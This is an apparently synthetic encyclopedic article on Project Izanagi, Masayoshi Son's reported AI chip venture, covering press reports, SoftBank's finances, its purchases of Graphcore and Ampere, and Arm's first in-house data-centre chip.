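# Project Izanagi: Masayoshi Son's reported $100 billion AI chip venture

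## The February 2024 report and the proposed $100 billion

Project Izanagi is the reported code name for Masayoshi Son's plan to raise as much as $100 billion for a company that would make artificial intelligence (AI) chips and compete with Nvidia. Son founded the Japanese investment company SoftBank Group. The name first appeared on 16 February 2024 in Bloomberg's *Masayoshi Son Seeks to Build a $100 Billion AI Chip Venture*, whose sources asked for anonymity because the talks were private. SoftBank declined to comment, and most public knowledge of Izanagi still comes from the press.

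Son is chairman and chief executive of SoftBank, which mainly owns stakes in other companies and raises money by selling those stakes or borrowing against them. In early 2024, Arm, a British processor designer, was the holding that mattered most to SoftBank's chip ambitions. SoftBank bought Arm for $32 billion in 2016, failed to sell it to Nvidia and then took it public in 2023, according to DatacenterDynamics's 2024 report on Izanagi. SoftBank has since moved much of its money into AI. By the end of 2025 it owned about 11% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

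At that point Arm licensed its architecture and did not sell chips. The architecture consists of an instruction set (the basic commands a processor can carry out) and ready-made processor designs. Licensees build these into their own chips and pay Arm a fee, usually with a royalty on each chip they ship. They also bear the expense of finishing the chips and the risk that nobody buys them. A company that sells finished chips keeps the whole sale price but takes on that expense and risk itself. Selling chips could also put Arm in competition with its own customers, including Nvidia.

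Arm's designs are best known as the basis of central processing units, or CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run a server's programs. Training or running an AI model involves multiplying enormous tables of numbers, which can easily be split into many small calculations done at once. This work also needs an AI accelerator, a chip built for such parallel calculation, and the CPU sends work to it. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen.

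Nvidia pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture its GPUs. The leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024) explained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also pay foundries to make their in-house chips. Owning the factories is far more expensive, because a single advanced plant can cost tens of billions of dollars.

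Nvidia's lead came from its software as well as its hardware. Programmers use its GPUs through CUDA, a software platform that works only with Nvidia's chips, and years of AI code rely on it. A customer who switches to another accelerator has to rework or replace some of that code, even if the new chip is just as fast. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank founder reportedly aims to raise $100 billion to build AI chip* noted that Nvidia had been developing CUDA for more than 16 years. Any rival would need a competitive design, foundry capacity and software that developers were willing to adopt. Money would help with all three, but it could not replace the time Nvidia had spent on CUDA.

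### What Bloomberg's sources claimed

Bloomberg attributed the figure of up to $100 billion to people with knowledge of the matter, and noted that it would far exceed Microsoft's investment of more than $10 billion in OpenAI. Only one person described how the money might be divided. In that scenario, which was under consideration, SoftBank would put in $30 billion and institutions in the Middle East might supply $70 billion.

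Other outlets soon dropped the qualifications. Evertiq's *SoftBank planning $100bn AI chip venture* said Gulf partners "will inject" the $70 billion, and Tom's Hardware wrote that Son "intends to invest" SoftBank's $30 billion. Mobile World Live called Izanagi a chip-manufacturing venture, although Bloomberg had not described any factories. All three retold Bloomberg's story, so their firmer wording is not further evidence.

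The sources were fairly consistent about the company's purpose. They said Son wanted it to complement Arm and saw a chance to create a business in the same league as the "Magnificent Seven", the group of very large American technology stocks that includes Nvidia. Son was running the project himself, and Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, was advising him as a technology expert and a member of SoftBank's board. When a Bloomberg television interviewer asked Haas about his part in Son's AI plans, he replied that the computing power and energy needed for artificial general intelligence were "great areas for us to be involved in", and added that he was speaking as head of Arm. He confirmed an interest in the market, but not the $100 billion venture.

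Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI that could match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Son named the project after Izanagi, a Japanese god of creation, partly because the name ends in the letters AGI, according to Bloomberg's sources. He had told Japanese business customers the previous October that he was convinced AGI would be real within ten years.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that Son had yet to settle how to fund the project or where to spend the money, and that the plan might change. It was also unclear which company would supply the technology to challenge Nvidia. According to one person, Son had tried to invest in a developer of large AI models and asked its leaders to help with the chip venture, but they turned him down. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had said whether Izanagi's processors would use Arm's instruction set. People who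 had worked with Son warned that he was known for changing his mind abruptly, and that many names and technologies came up in meetings with him. SoftBank and Arm declined to comment.

The $100 billion figure is hard to interpret without a spending plan. A company that designs accelerators and leaves production to a foundry would struggle to spend that much on design alone. The sum makes more sense if Son meant to buy existing companies, build factories or pay for the computers that would hold the chips, but Bloomberg's sources did not say which.

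### Whether the money was there

SoftBank had ¥6.2 trillion ($41 billion) in cash and cash equivalents at the end of 2023, according to Bloomberg. A $30 billion contribution would have used about 73% of it. SoftBank's *Financial Report 2024* (2024) gives almost the same amount, ¥6.187 trillion, for 31 March 2024, but this is a consolidated total that includes subsidiaries' cash. The notes to SoftBank's *Earnings Results for Q3 FY2023* (2024) explain that SoftBank excludes the cash of Arm, its telecoms subsidiary SoftBank Corp. and its Vision Funds when calculating its ratio of debt to assets, because they finance themselves. If Bloomberg's figure was also consolidated, Son had less than $41 billion to spend freely.

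The same results roughly indicate how quickly SoftBank could raise more. In the nine months to December 2023, it received $5.12 billion from selling 10% of Arm in the stock-market listing and $4.39 billion from contracts secured on its shares in the Chinese company Alibaba. The Vision Funds took in another $3.93 billion by selling investments. The total of $13.4 billion was less than half of what the Izanagi scenario required of SoftBank.

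SoftBank held far more of its wealth in Arm shares than in cash. Meyer (2024), in *SoftBank mulls $100 billion AI-chip play as big cash sloshes around*, put Arm's market value at $132 billion on 19 February, which made SoftBank's 90% stake worth about $119 billion. Selling a little under a quarter of Arm would have covered the $30 billion at that price, but a sale of that size would probably have pushed the price down. The shares had also reached that price only recently, after Arm gained roughly $50 billion in value in a single week. SoftBank could instead have borrowed against the shares, but that would have tied its solvency more closely to Arm's stock price.

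The other $70 billion had a precedent. In May 2017 SoftBank announced the first closing of its Vision Fund, a technology investment fund with a target of $100 billion, at just over $93 billion in commitments. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) had promised up to $45 billion and Mubadala, a state investor in Abu Dhabi, $15 billion, according to Gulf Business' *Saudi/Abu Dhabi-backed SoftBank fund closes with $93bn of capital* (2017). Together they made up nearly two-thirds of the total. SoftBank committed up to $28 billion, or 30%, the same proportion as in the Izanagi scenario. But it planned to contribute about $8.2 billion of that in Arm shares, leaving just under $20 billion in cash, and the fund would collect the money in stages over several years. Son could have structured Izanagi in a similar way, though nobody reported that he had.

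SoftBank disclosed that some of the fund's investors had asked for the Arm shares to go into the fund because they shared SoftBank's optimism about Arm's business. They got a financial interest but no control. The transfer required clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks.

The Vision Fund's record gave a Gulf investor reasons both to return and to stay away. The fund became the most prolific investor in technology start-ups, then lost heavily on some of them, most famously the office-rental company WeWork. DatacenterDynamics counted an $18 billion loss announced in May 2020 and another of $32 billion in the year to March 2023, and recalled that Son had called himself "embarrassed" and "ashamed". But SoftBank's results for the end of 2023 show a cumulative gain of $16.7 billion on the first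 Vision Fund, which PIF and Mubadala had backed, before taxes and the investors' share. The second fund had lost $19.0 billion. The first fund's gain was still modest for a fund of nearly $100 billion after six years.

Bloomberg did not name any Middle Eastern institution in connection with Izanagi. The idea that PIF or Mubadala would fund it is an inference from their investments in the Vision Fund. Neither they nor any other named Gulf investor is known to have publicly committed to Izanagi. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, later joined SoftBank as a founder of Stargate, a separate data-centre venture.

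### Sam Altman's separate search for chip money

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was also seeking Gulf money for chips that winter. He wanted to build a worldwide network of chip factories because he expected a shortage of AI chips by the end of the decade. Ludlow and colleagues reported in January that he had held talks with SoftBank and with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and that the G42 talks alone had focused on $8 billion to $10 billion. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions* gave the venture's code name as Tigris.

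In February the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman's chip project could cost as much as $7 trillion. According to a summary in eNCA's *OpenAI chief looking to raise trillions to reshape semiconductor sector*, Middle Eastern investors would pay for dozens of plants, which TSMC would build and run. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Son's $100 billion was a little under a fifth of those sales, which made it enormous for a new company but not absurd.

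Bloomberg reported that Son and Altman had discussed joining forces and raising money for chip manufacturing, but that Izanagi "in its current form" was separate from Altman's project. Altman wanted more manufacturing capacity for the whole industry, while Son wanted a company that would compete with Nvidia and strengthen Arm.

Son and Altman would have faced some of the same obstacles in Washington. On the day the Izanagi story appeared, TechCentral carried another Bloomberg report that Altman was telling investors he could not go ahead without US approval. Money from the Emirates could lead to a CFIUS review, and American officials were already worried about Gulf investors' links to China. The United States had also extended its export controls in October 2023 to require a licence for selling certain advanced chips to Saudi Arabia or the Emirates. Nobody reported that Son had sought similar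 approval, but a chip company with $70 billion of Middle Eastern money and close ties to Arm would very likely have needed it, because CFIUS had a say over Arm shares in 2017.

### First reactions

SoftBank's shares rose on the news by as much as 3.2% in early trading on Monday 19 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Stock Rises on CEO’s Plan for $100 Billion Chip Project* (2024), while Meyer put the gain at nearly 5%. Evertiq, a news site for the electronics industry, thought SoftBank was well placed for such a project because it had cash, a controlling stake in Arm and a habit of making large, risky bets, but these strengths do not explain why a customer would choose the new chip over Nvidia's.

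Tom's Hardware doubted that many would, given Nvidia's engineers, its hardware and CUDA. Meyer saw a legal risk in the link with Arm. Rival chipmakers depend on Arm's designs, so a close alliance between Arm and any one of them invites antitrust scrutiny. Regulators' objections had already ended Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm. He also recalled that SoftBank once held a $3.6 billion stake in Nvidia and sold all of it in early 2019.

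Some commentators were more troubled by the general enthusiasm for AI investment. Peers, in *AI Investor Rush Harks Back to ZIRP Days*, wrote that Son's plan and the soaring valuations of AI start-ups recalled early 2021, when near-zero interest rates had made borrowing cheap ("ZIRP" stands for zero interest-rate policy). DW's *AI chip race* (2024) reported fears of a financial bubble, though mainly over the trillions of dollars Altman was reportedly seeking.

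The most detailed objection came three months later, after a report that Arm itself would start making AI chips. XPU.pub's *Using It to Make AI Chips, SoftBank Would Risk Arm* (2024) argued that the data-centre market had little room for a new supplier, because buyers as large as Google and Meta could design their own accelerators if they wanted an alternative to Nvidia. It argued that the greater risk was to Arm. If Arm began to sell chips, its licensees might look elsewhere and its share price might fall. Because SoftBank had used Arm shares as security for loans, a failed chip venture could then cost Son much more than he had invested in it. A safer version, according to the article, would have Arm's engineers help start a separate chip business while Arm went on licensing as before. That is closer to what Bloomberg's sources had described in February, a new company alongside Arm.

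## Later press reports on partners, designs and dates

XPU.pub published its warning about Arm after Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper, reported in May 2024 on a chip division inside Arm. According to *Masayoshi Son's $64 billion AI gambit*, The Decoder's summary of the story, the division would have a prototype by spring 2025, and contract manufacturers could begin mass production that autumn. The summary gives no source for the plan and does not use the name Izanagi. The division may have been a new form of the venture Bloomberg had reported, or a second project that Son was running alongside it. Treating them as one plan is an inference, though a reasonable one, since both stories described Son using Arm to enter the AI chip market.

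Nikkei reported that Arm would initially pay the development costs, several hundred billion yen, with support from SoftBank. At The Decoder's exchange rate, ¥300 billion is about $1.9 billion, a believable price for designing an advanced chip. Chip development would have taken less than a tenth of the ¥10 trillion ($64 billion) in the story, which covered everything Son wanted to do in AI, including robotics, data centres, renewable power plants and acquisitions.

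Nikkei also reported that SoftBank might later spin the division off from Arm and hold it directly. That would have distanced the new chips from Arm's licensees, but only after Arm had paid for the early work and annoyed those licensees. SoftBank was already talking to TSMC and other manufacturers about production capacity.

### The failed talks with Intel

On 15 August 2024 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that talks between SoftBank and Intel about making an AI chip to compete with Nvidia had collapsed. Intel designs its own processors but also wants to manufacture chips for other companies, which would make it an alternative to TSMC. SoftBank blamed Intel and claimed that Intel could not meet its demands for volume and speed, according to Reuters' *SoftBank scraps AI chips tie-up plan with Intel, FT reports* (2024).

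This explanation comes from only one side, and Intel did not comment on it. The talks ended before Intel announced major cost cuts in early August, as TipRanks noted, so the cuts did not cause the breakdown. They do suggest that Intel was under strain. It had suspended its dividend and promised to cut 15,000 jobs, according to Fortune (2024).

The Financial Times itself may not have tied the talks to Izanagi, although most retellings suggest it did. Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank's Intel AI processor plans in doubt as insiders say it is* uses the name throughout, while Reuters introduced the plan simply as an AI chip that would compete with Nvidia.

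SoftBank then focused on TSMC, which was struggling to fill orders from existing customers, including Nvidia. The two companies had not reached an agreement by August. Intel had offered design expertise as well as factories. According to the Asia Business Daily's *SoftBank Discussed AI Chip Production with Intel but Talks Failed... Contacting TSMC*, SoftBank would need further partners to replace that expertise even if TSMC agreed to make the chips. The sources did not rule out a return to Intel, because so few companies can produce advanced AI chips.

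These reports make Nikkei's timetable hard to believe. A foundry usually needs several months to turn a finished design into the first samples, so a prototype in spring 2025 required a nearly complete design by the end of 2024. According to the Financial Times, SoftBank had no manufacturer in August 2024 and still needed help with the design. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the chip that SoftBank discussed with Intel would use Arm's architecture. Arm's engineers might have been further along with a separate chip, but in that case Nikkei and the Financial Times were describing different projects.

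### The pitch to Google and Meta

According to the same Financial Times report, Son asked Google and Meta for backing and money. Both spend heavily on Nvidia's GPUs and would gain from a cheaper alternative. But Tom's Hardware pointed out that Son's full plan would have made SoftBank their competitor, because the plan included software and data centres as well as chips.

The retellings differ on SoftBank's planned role in data centres, which affects how direct that competition would have been. Tom's Hardware described massive SoftBank-owned data centres with their own power plants. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank held talks with Intel about developing an AI chip* (2024) described a role in supplying electricity to customers' data centres. Google might reasonably have helped fund a new chip supplier, but it would have had much less reason to fund a rival cloud business.

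Son had also approached investors in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, again without a firm agreement. A second news outlet's report that he had sought money there gives some support to the Middle Eastern part of Bloomberg's February story.

### Bloomberg's second account

Bloomberg's *Masayoshi Son’s Next Great Hope is Taking Nvidia’s AI Crown* (22 December 2024) described a "bet-the-company" move that Son was quietly planning. He had just appeared beside Donald Trump at Mar-a-Lago and promised to invest $100 billion in the United States over four years. Bloomberg thought the chip plan would likely cost as much, perhaps more. That figure was Bloomberg's own estimate, separate from Son's public pledge, which was not limited to chips.

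Clarke reports in *SoftBank’s Izanagi AI processor could arrive in 2025, says report* that the sources this time included people involved with SoftBank and Project Izanagi. They gave new dates, with a prototype as early as summer 2025 and the first chips ready to ship in 2026. TipRanks presented these dates as Son's aim. A week later, Manners (2024), in *Softbank Izanagi AI processor expected next year*, described the chips as "shipping in volume in 2026". This is a much stronger claim, because a chip designer can send a few samples to a customer long before it has the foundry capacity to supply a market.

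According to Clarke's summary, SoftBank also asked hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, whether they wanted to contribute, which matches the earlier account of the approach to Google and Meta. Son was working with Haas to turn Arm from a licensor into a company that sells chips. As part of that effort, Arm had approached Intel in September about buying Intel's products business, which sells processors for personal computers and servers. The summer talks had been about Intel's ability to make and help design a chip for SoftBank, whereas a purchase would have given Arm a large existing chip business with its own engineers and customers. That September, Fortune described the purchase as a way for Arm to sell more products of its own, which Haas was keen to do. No sale followed, though SoftBank bought shares in Intel in 2025.

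Clarke added that Izanagi would "almost certainly" rely on Arm and on Graphcore, the British accelerator company SoftBank had bought earlier in 2024. This is a sensible guess given what SoftBank owned. Later writers have stated similar guesses more firmly. Jon Peddie Research, for example, describes Graphcore and Ampere, another SoftBank purchase, as already developing an Izanagi chip together.

### How far the reports support one another

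The main stories came from different reporters. TipRanks credits Min Jeong Lee and Ian King with Bloomberg's December article, and David Keohane, Kana Inagaki and Michael Acton with the Financial Times's account of the Intel talks. Nikkei has owned the Financial Times since 2015, but the two newsrooms work separately. Nikkei and the Financial Times both reported talks with TSMC, and the Financial Times and Bloomberg both reported appeals to big technology companies. Because separate newsrooms reported them, those conversations very probably took place.

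The reports may share sources. Few people would have known Son's plans in detail, so two newspapers that each quote "people familiar with the matter" may have spoken to the same person. Such people can usually say whom Son has met, whom he has put in charge and what he hopes to build. They offered very little about the chip, and the later reports give no speed or memory size for it, no signed manufacturing contract and no budget approved by SoftBank's board.

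Nikkei's report in May and the Financial Times's report in August disagree, but they may both have been accurate when published. Bloomberg had noted in February that Son was known for abruptly changing his mind, so his plans could have changed between the two reports.

### From a new company to the companies SoftBank owned

In Bloomberg's original story, carried by The Japan Times (2024), Son's plan involved "creating a company that can complement" Arm, and most of the money might come from outside. By May, Nikkei reported that the work would be done inside Arm and that Arm would pay for it. Son was still looking for outside backers in August, however, and by Clarke's account SoftBank was still approaching hyperscalers in December. The reports describe no backer who accepted. Meanwhile, SoftBank could buy chip companies without waiting for a backer, and each purchase brought engineers who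 already worked together.

In November, Bloomberg's *SoftBank Said to Have Weighed Potential Takeover of Marvell* (2025) reported that SoftBank had made overtures to the US chipmaker Marvell several months earlier, but that they could not agree on terms. The deal would have been the largest in the semiconductor industry's history. Bloomberg again cited people familiar with the matter, who said Son had studied Marvell on and off for years.

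Marvell helps large cloud companies design custom data-centre chips, so it could have supplied much of the expertise that SoftBank lost when the Intel talks failed. Bloomberg connected SoftBank's approach to Marvell with Son's wider bet on AI hardware, but the link with Izanagi is an inference. SoftBank and Marvell were no longer in active talks, although Bloomberg's sources thought SoftBank's interest might return, according to Saifutdinova. SoftBank, Arm and Marvell declined to comment. Even without Marvell, SoftBank stood to gain a designer of server processors, Ampere, which it had agreed to buy in March.

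TrendForce cited an earlier Financial Times report that Haas would unveil Arm's first in-house chip as early as summer 2025, with Meta as the first customer. If so, Meta, which Son had been asking to back his plan the previous year, would now be a customer of Arm's chip business. In late July 2025, however, Reuters reported only that Arm had increased its investment in possible chiplets (small chips that manufacturers combine in one package) and more complete products. Arm did unveil its own data-centre chip in March 2026 and told investors that it would add billions of dollars in revenue, according to *Arm CEO Haas in line to lead much of parent SoftBank's international* (Khushi, 2026).

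### Promised dates and public results

| Report | What it promised | Date promised | What was public by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, May 2024 | Prototype from Arm's AI chip division | Spring 2025 | No prototype; SoftBank had agreed to buy Ampere |
| Bloomberg, December 2024 | Izanagi prototype | Summer 2025 | No prototype |
| Financial Times, 2025, via TrendForce | Arm's first in-house chip, with Meta as customer | As early as summer 2025 | No chip, only Arm's increased investment in possible products |
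| Nikkei, May 2024 | Mass production of Arm's AI chip | Autumn 2025 | No Arm-made chip on the market |
| Bloomberg, December 2024 | First Izanagi chips ready to ship | 2026 | By early December, Arm's own data-centre chip but no known product under the name Izanagi |

The missed prototype dates are weaker evidence of delay than a missed date for mass production. Chip companies test early samples in private and may show them only to likely customers, so SoftBank or Arm could have had a working prototype in 2025 without announcing it. A chip on general sale would be harder to keep private because it needs customers, prices and technical documents.

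Arm unveiled a data-centre chip in March 2026, but it may be neither the AI chip that Nikkei reported nor the Izanagi processor that Bloomberg said was meant to compete with Nvidia. If it did come from the division Nikkei described, it was launched about a year after the prototype was due, which would be an ordinary interval for a new processor.

### Who was in charge

In February 2024, Bloomberg's sources said that Son was running Izanagi himself, with Haas as an adviser. Kumar (2026), in *SoftBank may elevate Arm CEO Rene Haas in AI strategy shift*, wrote that the Financial Times had reported that Yusaku Yamamoto, the head of SoftBank's automated trading arm, was put in charge of the project, but Kumar did not date that report. A trading executive would be a surprising choice to lead a chip company, but he might suit a project that still consisted largely of deals and financing.

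The claim needs some caution. Khushi does not mention Yamamoto in an account of the Financial Times's April 2026 story. Kumar wrote that Arm had developed its new chip with Graphcore, but Khushi does not mention this when describing the chip. Kumar also wrote that Izanagi covered chips for smartphones as well as data centres, but Bloomberg's sources had not described a smartphone chip in 2024.

On 9 April 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that Haas was in line to lead much of SoftBank's international business while remaining head of Arm. Khushi's summary for Reuters explicitly links the appointment to the project, giving its purpose as advancing "SoftBank's AI chip strategy, Project Izanagi". Deccan Herald, which carried a longer version, reported that the post would make Haas one of the most senior people working with Son. According to AI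 Directory, the people who described the plan warned that it still needed approval from both companies' boards and might change. SoftBank and Arm declined to comment to the Financial Times.

Twelve days later SoftBank confirmed the appointment. SoftBank Group's *SoftBank Announces Expanded Role for Rene Haas; Continues as Arm CEO* (2026) described his task as coordinating the semiconductor and AI companies within SoftBank Group International, which oversees some of the group's foreign subsidiaries, to make them more efficient. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Taps Arm CEO for Bigger Role in Masa’s Pivot to Chips* (2026) placed the move within Son's push into AI chipmaking and listed Arm, Ampere and Graphcore as SoftBank's chip companies. The anonymous sources were right about the job, but their claim that its purpose was to advance Izanagi remains unconfirmed.

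The Financial Times reported that Haas would not run the Vision Fund, through which SoftBank was investing in OpenAI, or SoftBank's energy business, which might power its data centres. He therefore gained influence over the companies that might design an accelerator, but Son still had to bring them together with the fund and the energy business. At the shareholders' meeting on 24 June 2026, Son named chips as one of four priorities, along with AI models, infrastructure and robotics, and signalled that he meant to stay in charge for another 10 to 15 years, according to Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion*. News reports from the second half of the year do not appear to mention the name Izanagi.

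## What the acquisitions, filings and chips show

SoftBank's announcements and Arm's securities filings are firmer evidence than the press reports. They show that SoftBank bought a struggling maker of AI accelerators and a designer of server CPUs, and that it pays Arm for design work on products that neither SoftBank nor Arm has named.

### Graphcore's processor and its lack of customers

SoftBank bought Bristol-based Graphcore in July 2024 without disclosing the price. In *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank*, Peddie estimated the price at $500 million to $600 million. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore* cited a lower figure of $400 million from the trade publication EE Times. Investors had valued the company at $2.77 billion in late 2020.

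Graphcore calls its accelerator an intelligence processing unit, or IPU. According to Tom's Hardware, the chip has 1,472 small processors and 900 megabytes of memory. The memory is split among the processors, so each has about 600 kilobytes beside it. Before a program starts, Graphcore's software divides the AI model into pieces and assigns each piece, with its data, to a processor. Each processor calculates using only the data in its own memory, then waits for all the others to finish. The processors then send one another the results they need for the next round, and the cycle repeats. Computer scientists call this method bulk synchronous parallel.

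A GPU keeps most of a model in separate memory chips next to the processor. Its cores fetch data from there, perform the same operation on many numbers at once and write the results back. This works very well for large, full tables of numbers, but the cores can sit idle while data arrives, and they do unnecessary work when many of the numbers are zero. An IPU uses outside memory less often, and its processors can each run different instructions, which helps with irregular calculations.

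The IPU's design has drawbacks too. Every processor waits for the slowest one, so the software has to divide the work evenly. The 900 megabytes of on-chip memory is also very little for a modern AI model. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so it would need 16 IPUs to fit in on-chip memory. A single A100, the Nvidia GPU that Tom's Hardware used for comparison, could hold it with memory left over. Tom's Hardware wrote that the IPU did not need external memory, but a reader objected in the comments that it does.

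The IPU's peak rate was not far below the A100's, at 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second against 312 trillion. Graphcore had also raised about $700 million and signed up Microsoft as an early customer. But in 2022 it had $2.7 million in revenue and lost $205 million, according to Peddie. It later cut its workforce by a fifth, to 494 people, and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea.

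Nigel Toon, Graphcore's chief executive, blamed a lack of investment. Peddie put more weight on CUDA and on customers' established ways of working. Both explanations are plausible, because building software to replace CUDA is expensive. Research laboratories and drug companies used IPUs productively, but the largest buyers stayed with GPUs. Graphcore's sales support the early doubts that customers would leave Nvidia for a new chip from Son.

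SoftBank has since put much more money into Graphcore. Digital Today, citing CNBC, reported that Graphcore issued a single share worth $457 million on 10 April 2026, and that a company spokesperson confirmed SoftBank as the investor. That is more than twice Graphcore's loss in 2022 and close to the estimated price of the whole company. A person familiar with both companies said the money was part of SoftBank's funding for Graphcore that year. In October 2025, Graphcore had announced that it would invest up to £1 billion in a campus in Bengaluru, India. Spending on this scale would make little sense without a new chip in development. But Peddie still lists the Bow IPU as Graphcore's latest commercial product. It has the same number of processors as the chip Tom's Hardware described.

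### Ampere's server CPUs

In March 2025 SoftBank Group agreed to buy Ampere Computing, a California chip designer, for $6.5 billion in cash. Ampere's lead investors, the investment firm Carlyle and the software company Oracle, sold their stakes. The US Federal Trade Commission ended its review early, according to Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank’s $6.5 Billion Deal for Chip Firm Ampere Wins FTC Nod* (2025). The deal closed on 25 November 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025).

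Renée James, a former president of Intel, founded Ampere in 2017. Its CPUs use Arm's instruction set and suit cloud data centres and AI inference (running a trained model), according to Converge Digest's *Ampere Joins SoftBank*. They compete with Intel and AMD server CPUs, which use the older x86 instruction set.

SoftBank said it expected the purchase of Ampere to strengthen its "capabilities in key areas" as it invested in AI infrastructure, including Stargate. Son said that artificial superintelligence would need "breakthrough computing power" and praised Ampere's expertise in semiconductors. These statements don't commit SoftBank to building an accelerator. Son may have wanted Ampere's experienced chip engineers to work on one, or he may simply have wanted to own a server CPU business.

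In February 2026, SoftBank's telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp. (2026), reported that it and Ampere had tested small language models on Ampere's CPUs. They also tested mixture-of-experts models, which need less computing power because they use only some of their parts for each calculation. The companies adapted the open-source program llama.cpp to the CPUs. They reported that this setup could run more jobs at once than typical GPU systems while using less power, and that models loaded much faster. Faster loading would help an operator who often switches between small models.

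They gave no figures for these gains and chose models that suit a CPU. The results don't apply to training large models, which still requires accelerators.

### Arm's first chip of its own

Arm (2026) announced its first finished chip on 24 March 2026, after more than three decades of licensing chip designs. Despite its name, the Arm AGI CPU is a general-purpose processor. It has up to 136 cores and a power rating of 300 watts, and TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process.

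Arm designed the chip for data centres that run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent's model runs on accelerators, but CPUs handle much of the work between the model's answers, such as moving data and coordinating the next step. Arm, which is selling the chip, expects such data centres to need more than four times today's CPU capacity per gigawatt, and estimates that a rack of its chips will perform more than twice as well as a rack of x86 processors.

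Meta helped develop the AGI CPU and is its lead customer. It plans to use the chip alongside MTIA, its in-house accelerator. Meta (2026) promised to publish its board and rack designs through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Arm named eight other customers, including OpenAI, Cloudflare and SAP, as well as Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions, which make AI accelerators that compete with Nvidia's.

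The AGI CPU could therefore work beside a future SoftBank accelerator, but it could not replace an Nvidia GPU, which is what Bloomberg's sources said Son wanted from Izanagi. Both names contain the letters AGI, perhaps because of the same enthusiasm for artificial general intelligence, but Arm did not mention Izanagi in its launch announcement.

Arm expects the chip to bring in $15 billion a year by fiscal 2031, according to Zacks. That is about three times Arm's total revenue of $4.92 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in March 2026. Haas expects an operating margin above 30% on the chip, according to eWeek's *‘A Defining Moment’*. At $15 billion in sales, that margin would produce more than $4.5 billion in operating profit, compared with Arm's pre-tax profit of $960 million in fiscal 2026.

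The orders so far are much smaller. In May 2026, Arm reported customer demand of more than $2 billion across fiscal 2027 and 2028, double its first forecast, according to Quartr's *Arm (ARM) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). But Haas warned that supply would become a problem beyond the first $1 billion of orders, and Arm's shares fell 5.6% in early trading (Quartz, 2026). By November, customers were turning that demand into purchase orders, and Arm was more confident of earning up to $2 billion from chips over the two years, according to Quartr's *Arm Q2 2027 earnings summary*.

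Very little of that money will arrive in fiscal 2027. Arm expected production to begin by the end of 2026 and was aiming for roughly $90 million in chip revenue between January and March 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ARM Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. The next year or so will test whether Arm can deliver the chips, but the $15 billion forecast depends on customers who have yet to order.

### Competing with its own licensees

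Critics had warned in 2024 that selling chips would put Arm in competition with the companies that license its designs. eWeek made the same point at the launch and named Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which all design their own Arm-based server CPUs.

Arm acknowledged in its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) that the new products could create "real or perceived conflicts" with important customers. Those customers might leave, switch to another architecture, withhold their product plans, demand better terms or go to court. Arm gets 57% of its revenue from five customers, so it could not easily absorb the loss of one. Two of the five are SoftBank and Arm China, a distributor for Arm that SoftBank partly owns.

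Arm has publicly responded that customers can still license a processor design or a larger ready-made block that includes several components, and can now also buy a finished chip. The chip should appeal most to companies that cannot afford to design their own. Arm also published supportive quotations from more than 50 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Some of those endorsements are weaker than they look. Amazon's James Hamilton praised Graviton, Amazon's own Arm-based CPU, and didn't mention the AGI CPU. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also spoke only of the long partnership with Arm. Google and Microsoft did welcome the new chip, but both also promoted their own chips.

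Arm's revenue is better evidence that its licensees have stayed. Between July and September 2026, its royalties rose 8% and its licensing revenue rose 50% from a year earlier, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*. But companies take years to design a chip and cannot quickly abandon an architecture, so any departures would take time to show up in royalties.

Arm's worst dispute with a licensee began before the AGI CPU existed. In 2022, Arm sued Qualcomm over technology that Qualcomm had gained by buying the company Nuvia. Arm largely lost in the trial court and has appealed. Qualcomm brought its own case in April 2024, accusing Arm of failing to deliver technology it owed, and later added claims of anti-competitive behaviour. Arm denies the accusations and expected a trial in the last quarter of 2026, according to its *Form 6-K* (2026).

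### SoftBank's payments to Arm

The best documentary evidence of a larger SoftBank chip project is in the notes to Arm's accounts, where Arm must disclose its dealings with related companies. Arm recorded $145 million in revenue from an unnamed SoftBank subsidiary in fiscal 2025 and $704 million in fiscal 2026. It recorded another $192.9 million between April and June 2026 and, according to AlphaSense, $209 million in the following quarter, which brings the total to about $1.25 billion. Arm's managers expected quarterly revenue from the subsidiary to stay near its latest level, which would come to more than $800 million a year.

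Arm's filings describe a consulting agreement that covers licences and technical advice, but on earnings calls its managers have called it a "technology licensing and design services agreement". A customer that buys design services from Arm normally wants help making a chip. The amount is also in line with the development costs Nikkei reported in May 2024, although Nikkei expected Arm to pay them at first, and under this agreement SoftBank pays Arm.

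By the end of June 2026, Arm had recognised about $1.04 billion in revenue under the agreement, but $577 million of it was still a contract asset, meaning revenue Arm has earned but cannot yet bill. On those figures, Arm had billed SoftBank for less than half of the work.

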